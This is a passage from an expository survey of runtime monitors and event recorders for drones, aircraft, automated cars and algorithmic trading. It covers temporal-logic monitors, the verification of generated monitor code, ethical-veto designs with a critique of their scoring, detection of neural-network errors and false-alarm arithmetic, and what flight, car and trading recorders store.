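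For rules about order, that region has to include the monitor's own state. If the drone must inspect tower A before tower B, the same position and speed next to tower B are acceptable only after it has inspected A. Abate and colleagues limit the method to safety properties, which can still include doing tasks in a fixed order and returning to a region periodically. They argue that guaranteeing a liveness property would amount to designing the whole controller, which runtime assurance is supposed to avoid.

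### Scoring how badly a rule fails

A drone that came a centimetre too close to a building and one that hit it would both get the verdict "violated". Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) note in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* that signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities, can also give a number for how strongly the system satisfies or violates a rule.

Suppose the drone must always stay at least 20 metres from people, and four successive readings give distances of 80, 55, 12 and 30 metres. Subtracting 20 from each gives margins of 60, 35, −8 and 10. For an "always" rule the score is the lowest margin:

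score = min(60, 35, −8, 10) = −8

The negative sign means the drone broke the rule, and the number means it was 8 metres too close at the worst moment. For an "eventually" rule, the score would be the highest margin, here 60, because the drone has to satisfy the rule only once. After two readings, the "always" score was still positive, but it had fallen from 60 to 35, and a monitor could have used the fall as a warning.

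The score doesn't measure how long the violation lasted. A drone that was at 12 metres for one reading gets −8, the same as a drone that hovered there for an hour. The score also covers only the moments when the sensor took a reading. If that sensor can be wrong by 10 metres, a score of −8 doesn't prove that the drone broke the rule.

### Copilot, R2U2 and RTLola

Aerospace engineers have several tools that generate monitors from rules. One is Copilot, which NASA uses on experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers. An engineer describes each measurement as a stream, an endless sequence of values, and combines streams into a condition. Copilot then generates C code that calls a chosen function whenever the condition holds. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's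 Langley Research Center. The monitors read messages from the other flight software and gave a warning before a potentially dangerous change of mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

R2U2 can run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes a version for an unmanned aircraft whose standard design already included such a chip. The monitor only read sensor values from the aircraft's data bus and wrote nothing to it. The engineers therefore did not have to alter the flight software or add hardware, either of which could have introduced new faults. R2U2 also estimated the aircraft's health statistically. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) cites other runtime verification projects on a sounding rocket, the robot Robonaut2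 and a small satellite.

RTLola is also based on streams but emphasizes statistics over periods of real time. Baumeister and colleagues used it to build a monitor for superARTIS, the German Aerospace Center's unmanned helicopter, which can carry 85 kilograms. The mission was reconnaissance inside a geofence, a boundary on the map that the helicopter must not cross. The monitor tests all 12 sides of the fence in parallel, and its FPGA version needs at most about 2 watts. The monitor gets its data from the helicopter's logger, which already collects readings from all the position sensors.

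The paper's plot of the flight path shows the helicopter briefly crossing the fence several times, possibly because its estimate of its own position was wrong. To show how unreliable GPS can be, the team pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, and the GPS speed was off by up to 1.5 metres per second. Much of the RTLola specification therefore checks the sensors. It issues a warning if too few satellites are in range too often within five seconds, and an alarm if the GPS position differs by more than half a metre from the position calculated from the accelerometer.

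The accelerometer check also shows how hard it is to choose a limit. The monitor adds up accelerations to get a speed and speeds to get a position, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² makes the position wrong by half a metre after ten seconds. Unless engineers correct for this, the alarm will soon go off on a helicopter with nothing wrong.

### Proving that the monitor matches the rule

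A tool that generates monitors can itself contain mistakes, and a faulty monitor might crash or fail to give a warning when one is needed. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that earlier checks on Copilot's generated code looked only for certain arithmetic errors and could not show that the code did what the rule required. Scott and colleagues have since built a verifier that produces a proof of this for each monitor. Building the verifier took just under a year, far less time than proving the whole Copilot compiler correct would have taken.

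The running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. The rule treats the temperatures as an endless stream, but the C code keeps only five in memory and overwrites the oldest each time. To show that this makes no difference, the verifier first proves that the rule and the code start with the same five values. It then proves that if they agree at one point, they will still agree after any next reading, so by induction they always agree. Finally, it proves that both turn the heating on or off in the same circumstances. An automatic solver completes all the proofs, including five small ones for the start and 44 for the step.

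The work uncovered several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have fixed. Some generated programs accessed memory incorrectly. In another case, a function that should return the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, although Copilot's definition gives 0. Testers could easily miss an error like that if they didn't test zero.

The proof still depends on software that nobody has proved correct, including the verifier's own models of Copilot and C and the Clang compiler, which processes the C code. For arithmetic with decimals, the verifier normally checks only that the rule and the code perform the same operations in the same order. Scott and colleagues also distinguish between verifying a monitor, which means showing that the code matches the rule, and validating it, which means showing that the rule matches what people intended. Their tool only verifies monitors. For the Langley flights,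 the team also ran tests, which showed that the monitors did not crash and used a limited amount of time and memory.

### Ethical rules as limits

Temporal logic can express ethical rules as well as physical ones. If we replace the symbol *zone* with *endangering*, meaning "the drone is endangering a bystander", then □¬endangering is an ethical rule with the same form as a geofence. But the logic doesn't determine whether *endangering* is true. A drone can calculate from its coordinates whether it is inside a polygon, but somebody has to decide what counts as endangering a person and how to measure it.

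Whether a monitor can check a rule also depends on the rule's form. Prohibitions are usually safety properties, so a monitor can detect when a system breaks them. Duties to do something, such as helping an injured person, are liveness properties until someone adds a deadline, and choosing the deadline is partly an ethical decision.

Some systems with ethical-sounding names avoid this difficulty. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) proposes a "constitutional" monitor for small satellites, but its rules are physical limits derived from orbital mechanics.

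Arkin, Ulam and Duncan made a more direct attempt in a 2009 Georgia Tech technical report. They proposed an "ethical governor", whose purpose, according to the report's title, is "constraining lethal action in an autonomous system". Khan and Yairi model part of their own monitor on it and describe it as inhibiting or flagging actions that break a rule. It therefore works like the runtime assurance in aircraft, with ethical constraints in place of limits on altitude or g-force. A veto of this kind only rules out actions, so it gives no guidance when every available action harms someone, or when several actions are permissible and one is clearly better.

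### A monitor for faults and ethics together

Khan and Yairi try to deal with both situations. Their design combines three components that engineers usually keep separate: a module that detects faults and predicts failures, a module that checks decisions against ethical rules, and a tamper-evident ledger that records what happened. They argue that faults often create the ethical problem. The delivery drone, for example, would not have been choosing between patches of ground if its motor had been working.

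The ethics module starts with three rules that no action may break. The aircraft must always stay out of no-fly zones, the risk to bystanders must not exceed a maximum, and the predicted probability of failure must not exceed a threshold. An event manager combines the alerts from both modules and follows a fixed order of priority, with safety of life first, then the law, the aircraft itself, the mission and efficiency. If several actions remain, the system picks the one with the highest score:

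score = wₛ × passenger safety + wₚ × public safety − penalty

The weights wₛ and wₚ express how much each group counts, and the penalty applies to breaches of softer rules.

Two of the three fixed rules would be familiar to any aviation engineer. The limit on bystander risk is closer to what people usually mean by ethics, but Khan and Yairi give no method for calculating that risk from what the aircraft can observe. The order of priority doesn't help when passengers and bystanders are both in danger, because both come under safety of life, so the decision then depends entirely on the score.

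### The field or the lake

In the main scenario, an electric aircraft carrying passengers has to land because of a rotor fault and a failing battery. Landing in a nearby field gives the passengers a 90% chance of survival but endangers people on the ground. Landing in a lake further away gives them an 80% chance, with almost no risk to anyone else. The main software accounts only for the passengers, so it chooses the field. About two seconds later, the ethics module overrides it and sends the aircraft to the lake.

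Khan and Yairi weight passengers and public equally, at 0.5 each, and give the field a penalty of 0.3 for exposing bystanders. They report a score of 0.55 for the field, but their numbers give 0.45 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.40. Their score of 0.875 for the lake is correct, so the mistake doesn't change the choice. Recalculating with other weights, however, reveals a more serious problem.

| | Field | Lake |
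|---|---|---|
| Passenger safety | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Public safety | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Penalty | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 0.40 | 0.875 |
| **Score if only passengers count** | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Score if only the public counts** | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| **Score with equal weights and no penalty** | 0.70 | 0.875 |

The lake ranks above the field even when the public is given no weight, even though the field is safer for passengers. This is because of the penalty of 0.3. Any penalty above 0.1 would put the lake first for every choice of weights that add up to one. Without the penalty, the lake would still rank first at equal weights, but the field would rank first if passengers had more than about 82% of the weight.

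The design calls for the ledger to record the weights and the score behind each decision. With this penalty, however, the aircraft would have gone to the lake under any weights, so an auditor who read in the log that passengers and public had equal weight would be wrong to conclude that this was the reason. The log excerpt that Khan and Yairi print gives only the time, a short description of each event and a cryptographic fingerprint, without weights or scores.

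The penalty also appears to count danger to bystanders twice, since that danger has already lowered the field's public safety from 0.95 to 0.50. There may be a good reason for this. Khan and Yairi mention that bystanders have not consented to the risk, and many people would agree that this gives bystanders a stronger claim than passengers. But the ethical judgement lies in the choice of 0.3, and they do not explain how they arrived at it.

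The score also leaves out the number of people involved. Suppose the aircraft has four passengers, and each bystander near the field has a 30% chance of dying, the figure Khan and Yairi give elsewhere for the risk of harm to the public. Landing in the lake would then kill an average of 0.8 people. Landing in the field would kill an average of 0.4 passengers plus 0.3 for each bystander, for a total of 0.7 with one bystander and 1.0 with two. Someone who wants to save the most lives would choose the field with one bystander and the lake with two. Someone who thinks it wrong to shift danger onto outsiders might choose the lake in both cases. The formula can't represent this disagreement because it doesn't include the number of people.

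### An engine failure and a swarm

In another scenario, a drone watches a wildfire about 70 kilometres from its base while its fuel pump deteriorates. The log records a warning at time 60, when the probability of failure reaches 50%, and an order to return at time 80, when that probability reaches 80%. The drone lands safely at time 102. Khan and Yairi conclude that the override prevented a catastrophic loss.

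Their model doesn't support so much confidence. It gives the probability that the pump has failed by time t as 1 − e^(−εt), where ε is a constant rate. If this reaches 80% at time 80, only one drone in five would still have a working pump when the order came. A drone that did would need it for another 22 units of time, presumably minutes, and the chance of failure on the way home would be

1 − 0.2^(22/80) ≈ 0.36

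The drone would therefore fail to land safely in roughly a third of cases. The logged times do not fit the model either. If the probability reaches 80% at time 80, it should pass 50% at about time 34, not 60. The exponential model also has a constant failure rate, which means a pump that has survived to time 80 is no more likely to fail in the next minute than a new one. A model of a deteriorating pump should have a failure rate that rises over time.

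The rule that triggers the return is also flawed, because it sends the drone home when the pump is already predicted to fail before the drone gets there. Unless the prediction includes a generous margin, the drone has to start back while the pump's predicted remaining life is still longer than the journey, just as the rover returns to its charging station while its battery can still cover the trip.

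The last scenario involves ten drones near a no-fly zone. GPS drift carries one of them towards the boundary, and the system detects the drift, vetoes the drone's course and turns it away. The formulas, however, detect drift by comparing the drone's reported position with its true position. The true position is available in a simulation but not in flight, where the drone would need a comparison between sensors like the one in RTLola. The veto condition also becomes true only once the drone is inside the zone, although the log records that the veto prevented an incursion.

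Khan and Yairi add a measure of fairness, which is each drone's share of the total time that the group spends close to the zone. With ten drones, each should have about 10%. They say that drones have no moral claims and that the aim is to spread risk and workload evenly. The measure can help find faults, since a drone with a much larger share than the others probably has a problem. But if all ten spent twice as long near the zone, the shares would not change, even though people living under the flight path would be worse off.

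### What the simulations support

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than these scenarios could establish. It reports that "across Monte Carlo simulations", meaning many runs with randomly varied conditions, the combined system consistently missed fewer failures and committed fewer ethical violations than a system with either module alone. The body of the paper contains no such results. It doesn't give the number of runs or count the failures and violations for the three systems. The evidence consists of three worked examples in which the system does what its designers intended.

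Khan and Yairi also acknowledge that running the fault prediction, the ethics check and the ledger together could overload an onboard computer, and that an oversensitive ethics module could interrupt too many flights. The module also cannot block an action if nobody thought to write a rule against it. They ask whose ethics the system should encode, since countries weigh risks against each other differently. If the permanent record shows that the software considered an unethical option and rejected it, someone could later take the entry out of context and use it against the operator.

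Unlike an ordinary geofence, the design specifies what should happen when a fault alarm and an ethical rule conflict, so a regulator can dispute the order of priority before an accident. It also records both the action that the main software proposed and the one that replaced it. A flight recorder that stored only the final course would show an aircraft heading for a lake, but not why. Because Khan and Yairi published their formula and inputs, anyone can find the error in the field's score. An investigator could do the same after a real landing if the log kept the inputs, the weights and the penalty.

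The delivery drone's fixed limit on bystander risk might alone have ruled out the grass beside the cycle path, but only if the drone had estimated the risk correctly. Its estimate would have depended on the neural network that labels the ground, which can miss a cyclist.

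## Can a monitor tell when a learned component is likely to be wrong?

If the drone's camera network labels the grass "clear" while a cyclist rides towards it, a monitor that relies on that label will allow the landing, even if engineers have proved the monitor correct. Similarly, if the network on an aircraft that lands by camera mistakes a taxiway for the runway, a monitor that calculates the aircraft's position from the network's output will report that the aircraft is well lined up with the runway.

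Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want learned components to report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, so that later stages don't treat an uncertain prediction as fact. It is hard to tell when this has happened during a flight, because no correct answer is available to check the prediction against.

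### Unfamiliar input and confident errors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates several reasons a network can be wrong, using the task of finding a runway in a camera image. One is that the aircraft may have left the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. Here these include clear daylight and a position within three nautical miles of the runway, inside a cone of normal approach angles. Position sensors can show that an aircraft is outside the cone without using the image.

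An image inside the domain may still be unlike the training data, in which case researchers call it "out of distribution". A desert runway might be out of distribution if all the training runways lay among green fields. The network may fail on such an image, but it may also process it correctly.

The network can also fail on an image that closely resembles its training data, often for no reason engineers can identify, and its reported confidence may still be high. If the drone missed the cyclist on an ordinary sunny afternoon, inside its permitted area, checking the weather or the novelty of the image would have revealed nothing unusual.

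### Trying every input in advance

Engineers can find out exactly when a network is wrong if they can test it on every possible input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The designers of such a system calculate the best advice for each combination of distance, direction and other quantities, and store it in a table. The table for the real system needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. Neural networks can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but they get some entries wrong.

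The team ran its networks on every entry in the table and stored the entries they got wrong. In flight, the system first looks up the current situation in this list of errors. If it finds a match, it gives the stored advice, and otherwise it gives the network's. This combination, called a safety net, is right for every entry in the table even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the list longer.

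For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks were right on 99.65% of entries, and the whole safety net took up 4.76 MiB. For vertical manoeuvres, they were right on 97.77%, and the safety net took up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the list of errors. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB table, which belongs to a more complete system. Their simplified horizontal system has about 2.2 million entries, so a plain table with one byte of advice per entry would need about 2 MiB, less than the safety net. The plain vertical table would need about 35 MiB, although the team estimates that a more compact list of errors could shrink the vertical safety net to 20 MiB. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the method gives correct answers than that it saves memory.

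The guarantee also covers only the situations in the table. Real distances and angles fall between the table's entries, and the system rounds to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to these in-between values for later work.

The method cannot be applied to camera images. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, which is far too many to list in a table of which ones contain a cyclist.

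### A second opinion from a simpler algorithm

A simple algorithm can't recognise a cyclist, but it may be able to tell that something is in the way. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a geometric algorithm groups lidar readings into objects, and the car brakes if the network has missed one of them. Engineers have proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height y is large enough for its distance x:

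y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the algorithm would be certain to detect a 70-centimetre obstacle within 50 metres, but a 30-centimetre one only within 10 metres. The car therefore has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

This check has no information about lanes, so the car also brakes for harmless objects beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use the lane boundaries that the learned software detects. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything beyond the adjacent lanes.

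Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use the output of a learned component, because errors in that output can cause errors in the monitor. Bansal and colleagues allow it when the output comes from a function that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The monitor can therefore use lane detection, but not a step that prepares sensor data for the obstacle detector, since a single fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

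They prove that if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, the car stays as safe as it was under the earlier design. The price appears when both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes an unsafe action directly, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of an unsafe action is then

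- f₁ under Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) under Synergistic Simplex.

The increase is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues call it, only for some values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%, compared with 91% for a car with no monitor. The two failures may also happen together more often than they would if they were independent. In the team's implementation, one large network supplies both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensors, so glare or fog could disrupt both.

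The team tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned software miss a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs, while the cars protected by Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex stopped every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no car hit anything, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one run of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. The tests assumed static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. They measure how much needless braking the design avoids, but not how much risk it adds when lane detection is wrong.

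In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) tried a lidar check on a real delivery vehicle. A dependability cage is a set of monitors around the driving software. In this version, one monitor calculates a safe zone that grows with the vehicle's speed and bends with its steering. The monitor triggers an emergency stop if the lidar detects an object inside the zone. Another monitor triggers a stop if the camera image is not sharp enough. Only a human safety driver, who may be at a remote control centre, can release the brake. The driver can also let the vehicle continue slowly with a smaller safe zone, for example where the road narrows.

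On a test track, the team drove the vehicle at a static obstacle at roughly 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it always stopped at least a metre short. After the team filtered out stray lidar readings, the vehicle drove several laps without a needless stop. These tests were qualitative and produced no failure rates, so they show that engineers can make the cage work at low speed, but not how reliable it would be on a street.

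The sharpness check can detect leaves on the lens, but a network can misread even a sharp picture. The original concept also included a monitor for unfamiliar situations, which this project did not implement. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) proposes building this monitor with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder learns only from the training data, a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

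### How well do the warning signs work?

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images, of which the network got 20.2% wrong. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the operational design domain. Another measured each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy, and rejected images with values that were extreme for the training data. The third compared the values in a late layer of the network with the ranges that the same layer had produced during correct detections.

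The shares below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 21% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% |
| Values inside the network | 11% | 20% |
| All three together | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the three monitors together did only slightly better than chance. The network was wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% with no monitor. Only the monitor inside the network was clearly better than random rejection. The comparison understates the value of the position check a little, because that check is supposed to reject aircraft outside the approved cone even when the network is right.

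The results changed when the team added noise to the images. The image-properties monitor rejected 99.8% of the images with the mildest noise, although the network still got 68% of them right. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor inside the network caught only 6% of those errors. That monitor examines values attached to each runway the network detects, so it may have had nothing to examine when the network detected no runway.

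Confidence scores have a similar weakness. A network usually gives each detection a score, and a low score is a reason for doubt, but a cyclist the network misses may have no score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this on 6,019 lidar frames from road scenes. In 15% of the frames, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Given one frame with such a miss and one without, a monitor based on confidence would pick out the frame with the miss only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because crowded frames give the detector more chances both to miss something and to produce one very confident detection.

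Another approach is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This can expose cases where the training data did not determine the answer. But networks trained on similar data can agree on the same wrong answer, and running several of them takes more computing power.

Monitors can also measure how far the values inside the network are from those it produced on training data. In Yatbaz and colleagues' test, this picked out the bad frame 62% of the time. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), three such methods scored only 52% to 54% at detecting when a camera network had missed people in ordinary photographs. The best of them reached 69% on drawings, paintings, bad-weather photographs and other unfamiliar images. Distance measures novelty reasonably well, but most of the errors on ordinary photographs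 had little to do with novelty.

Zimmermann and colleagues instead trained a monitor on examples of the detector's successes and failures. The monitor compares the values inside the detector with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. On ordinary photographs, it picked out the bad image 93% of the time. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

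On the unfamiliar images, the same threshold raised the share of people found from 29% to only 34% on average. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts the paper's results. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, and the team has not yet measured the delay this adds.

### Six false alarms a minute

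Even a much better monitor would give mostly false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose a network is wrong in one frame out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of the errors but also raises an alarm on 1% of the correct frames. A million frames would contain

- 100 errors, of which the monitor catches 95
- 999,900 correct frames, of which 9,999 set off a false alarm.

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. At ten frames a second, a million frames last about 28 hours, so the monitor raises about six false alarms a minute and three or four real ones an hour. Catching every error would add only five real alarms over the million frames. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

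Current monitors fall far short of that. To catch 95% of the bad frames, Yatbaz and colleagues' best version raised an alarm on 76% of the good ones, which at ten frames a second would mean about 455 false alarms a minute. Their detector fails so often that 15% of all frames were bad, and an alarm would raise the probability that a frame was bad only to 18%. Zimmermann and colleagues' 5% false alarm rate would mean 30 false alarms a minute.

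Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting until several frames give the same result before raising an alarm. The table applies this rule to the example monitor, assuming that each frame's result is independent of the others and that the error lasts just long enough to satisfy the rule.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Errors caught | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single frame | 6 per minute | 95% | None |
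| 2 frames in a row | 3 or 4 per hour | 90% | 0.1 s |
| 3 frames in a row | 1 in 28 hours | 86% | 0.2 s |
| 3 of the last 4 frames | 1 in 9 hours | 99% | 0.2 to 0.3 s |

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres during the 0.2-second delay, so it has to start braking that much earlier. At two frames a second, the rate in Yatbaz and colleagues' data, three frames in a row would take a full second, during which the drone would travel 20 metres. Errors too short for the rule go unnoticed, although a single missed frame often does little harm.

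The independence assumption is more doubtful. Consecutive frames look alike, so low sun or a strange shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If 1% of correct frames still give false alarms, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the rule of three in a row gives about 46 false alarms an hour instead of one every 28 hours.

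This may partly explain why a longer memory helped Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor so little. The monitor learned to use previous frames as well as the current one, so it did not have to wait for a run of alarms. With four frames covering 1.5 seconds, its false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 82% to 76%.

Engineers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Synergistic Simplex releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so a car can do it more often. A drone with working motors could hover for a second while it collects more frames, but the delivery drone, with its faulty motor, may not have had time to do so.

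## What do the recorders in aircraft, cars and financial markets keep?

If the drone's network labelled the grass "clear" and no monitor flagged the label, an investigator would want to see the image, the label and how close the network came to producing a different one. The recorders now compulsory in aircraft and cars store none of this. Regulators designed them for machines that people control, so they mostly record how the machine moved and who or what was steering it.

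### Two recorders in an airliner

An event recorder is a protected device or file that stores selected data about a system's operation for later investigation. Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 measurements. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and Boeing 737s built after that date must record all 91. Some older aircraft need to record only 18. The list has grown partly because of accidents. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) followed investigators' recommendations after accidents to two 737s that already carried flight data recorders.

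The parameters kept by a flight recorder include the pilot's control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces, so investigators can tell whether the pilot commanded a dive. They also include the autopilot's mode and, where the equipment supplies them, the altitude, speed and heading selected for it. A conventional autopilot follows explicit rules, so engineers who know the mode, the target and the measurements can often work out what it should have done. They could not do the same for a neural network that uses a camera, because none of the parameters contains an image.

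An aircraft's flight data recorder runs from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline keeps the data from the last 25 hours of operation. After a serious accident that ends the flight, the airline must remove the recorder and keep the data for at least 60 days. It must also keep the documents needed to convert the stored values into physical units. Every recorder has a device to help searchers find it under water. The industry standard ED-112 requires the memory to survive an impact of 3,400 g and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

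The voice recorder picks up radio calls, alarms, engine noise and the crew's conversation. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recording includes what pilots say about their intentions and shows how well they understand the situation. It is the closest thing aviation has to a record of reasoning, and it exists because two pilots have to talk to work together. On an aircraft without a crew, the same recorder would capture motor noise and alarms but no deliberation.

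Cockpit voice recorders held 30 minutes of sound when they came into use in 1966, and the US requirement later rose to two hours. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest sound. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more since, in which the recorder overwrote the sound investigators needed before they could obtain it. In one of these events, an airliner nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco.

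The US minimum for cockpit voice recordings is rising to 25 hours. The new minimum applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025, and existing airliners must comply by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. Smaller new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder follow in 2027 or 2029, depending on their weight. Europe has required 25 hours on aircraft above 27 tonnes built since January 2021. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one.

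Pilots objected to the longer recordings. They feared that outsiders would obtain them, that employers would use them for discipline, and that crews would start to censor themselves, which could cause accidents. The United States Code already restricts access. The NTSB may publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, but not the sound. A separate section, *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, limits how far parties to a lawsuit can demand the rest. The FAA may not use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, so the pilots' worry about their employers remains.

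These limits encourage crews to speak freely. They also affect accountability, because the regulator may not base a penalty on the recording, even though it can help to explain a decision.

### Twenty seconds before a crash

A car's crash recorder covers a much shorter period. It continually overwrites a small temporary memory and saves the contents permanently only if an airbag inflates or the impact exceeds a threshold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-vehicle regulator, does not require carmakers to install recorders, but sets standards for those they install. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that meets these standards.

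Seven of the quantities describe the time before the crash: speed, accelerator or throttle, brake, engine speed, steering, and the status of the anti-lock brakes and stability control. Only the first three are compulsory. Recorders must currently store five seconds of readings, at two per second. The new standard requires 20 seconds at ten per second, which raises the number of readings for each quantity from about 10 to about 200. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), large manufacturers must meet the new standard in a quarter of their recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031.

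The change follows a Virginia Tech study, which found that existing recorders missed the start of the driver's steering manoeuvre in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. Twenty seconds of recording would cover the driver's actions in 90% of the cases studied. The engineering body SAE International replied that most of the extra data would show normal driving, and that the study had examined how drivers behave rather than why crashes happen. NHTSA answered that driver error often causes crashes.

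That answer is reasonable for a car with a driver, but it becomes weaker as the car takes over the driving. In an automated car, the network can miss an obstacle, much as a driver can fail to look, and none of the seven quantities would show the network's error. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted data on object detection and deteriorating sensors, and the NTSB said investigators need more data to fully understand crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA judged additional data to be outside the scope of the rule but may return to it.

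Several organizations also asked for a trigger for collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A cyclist is light compared with a car, so a collision that seriously injures the cyclist may not inflate an airbag, and the recorder may save nothing.

Europe has required event data recorders in all new cars and light vans since July 2024 under UN Regulation 160, in which NHTSA counts 23 mandatory pre-crash data elements. In the United States, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else needs a legal exception to read them, so an injured cyclist has no automatic right to do so.

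### Who was driving?

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and their distance without the driver's attention. It requires these cars to have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which stores events instead of continuous measurements. Events include switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Each entry gives the type of event, the time to the second and, for some events, a reason from a fixed list. The software version at the time of each event must also be identifiable.

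In an invented crash, the entries might read as follows:

- 14:02:10, system switched on
- 14:31:05, driver asked to take over, unplanned event
- 14:31:09, system switched off by steering
- 14:31:11, collision detected

The entries show that the driver had been in control for about two seconds and had received about six seconds' warning. These times matter when a court divides responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. But "unplanned event" could mean roadworks, heavy rain or an obstacle that the car recognized late, and the court can't tell which from the record.

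The United States has no equivalent requirement. A technical committee of the IEEE, the engineers' association, asked NHTSA to adopt its standard for such recorders, IEEE 1616.1. NHTSA declined in May 2026 because the proposal it was considering covered only crash recorders. It also reported that UN members were developing a global regulation for automated driving systems, which may include a DSSAD requirement. If the United States votes for a global DSSAD regulation, NHTSA will have to open a rulemaking to consider it, but will not have to adopt it as written.

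### Limits and records in automated trading

Aviation and car regulators have mostly treated monitors and recorders as separate equipment with separate rules. The EU and the United States require both for automated trading.

Under RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm, software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before it leaves the firm. Suppose a firm allows orders of up to €1 million, at prices within 5% of the market. If a share is trading at €30, the software would block an order for 40,000 shares because it would be worth €1.2 million. It would also block an order for 1,000 shares at €33, because that price is 10% above the market. Another control disables a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.

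These checks are a simple form of runtime assurance, because the monitor reads price and quantity directly from the order and doesn't have to estimate anything from a camera. RTS 6 also requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This is a better fallback than most aircraft have, since a firm can stop trading at any moment. However, it does not undo completed trades, so the firm may be left with a large holding that is losing value.

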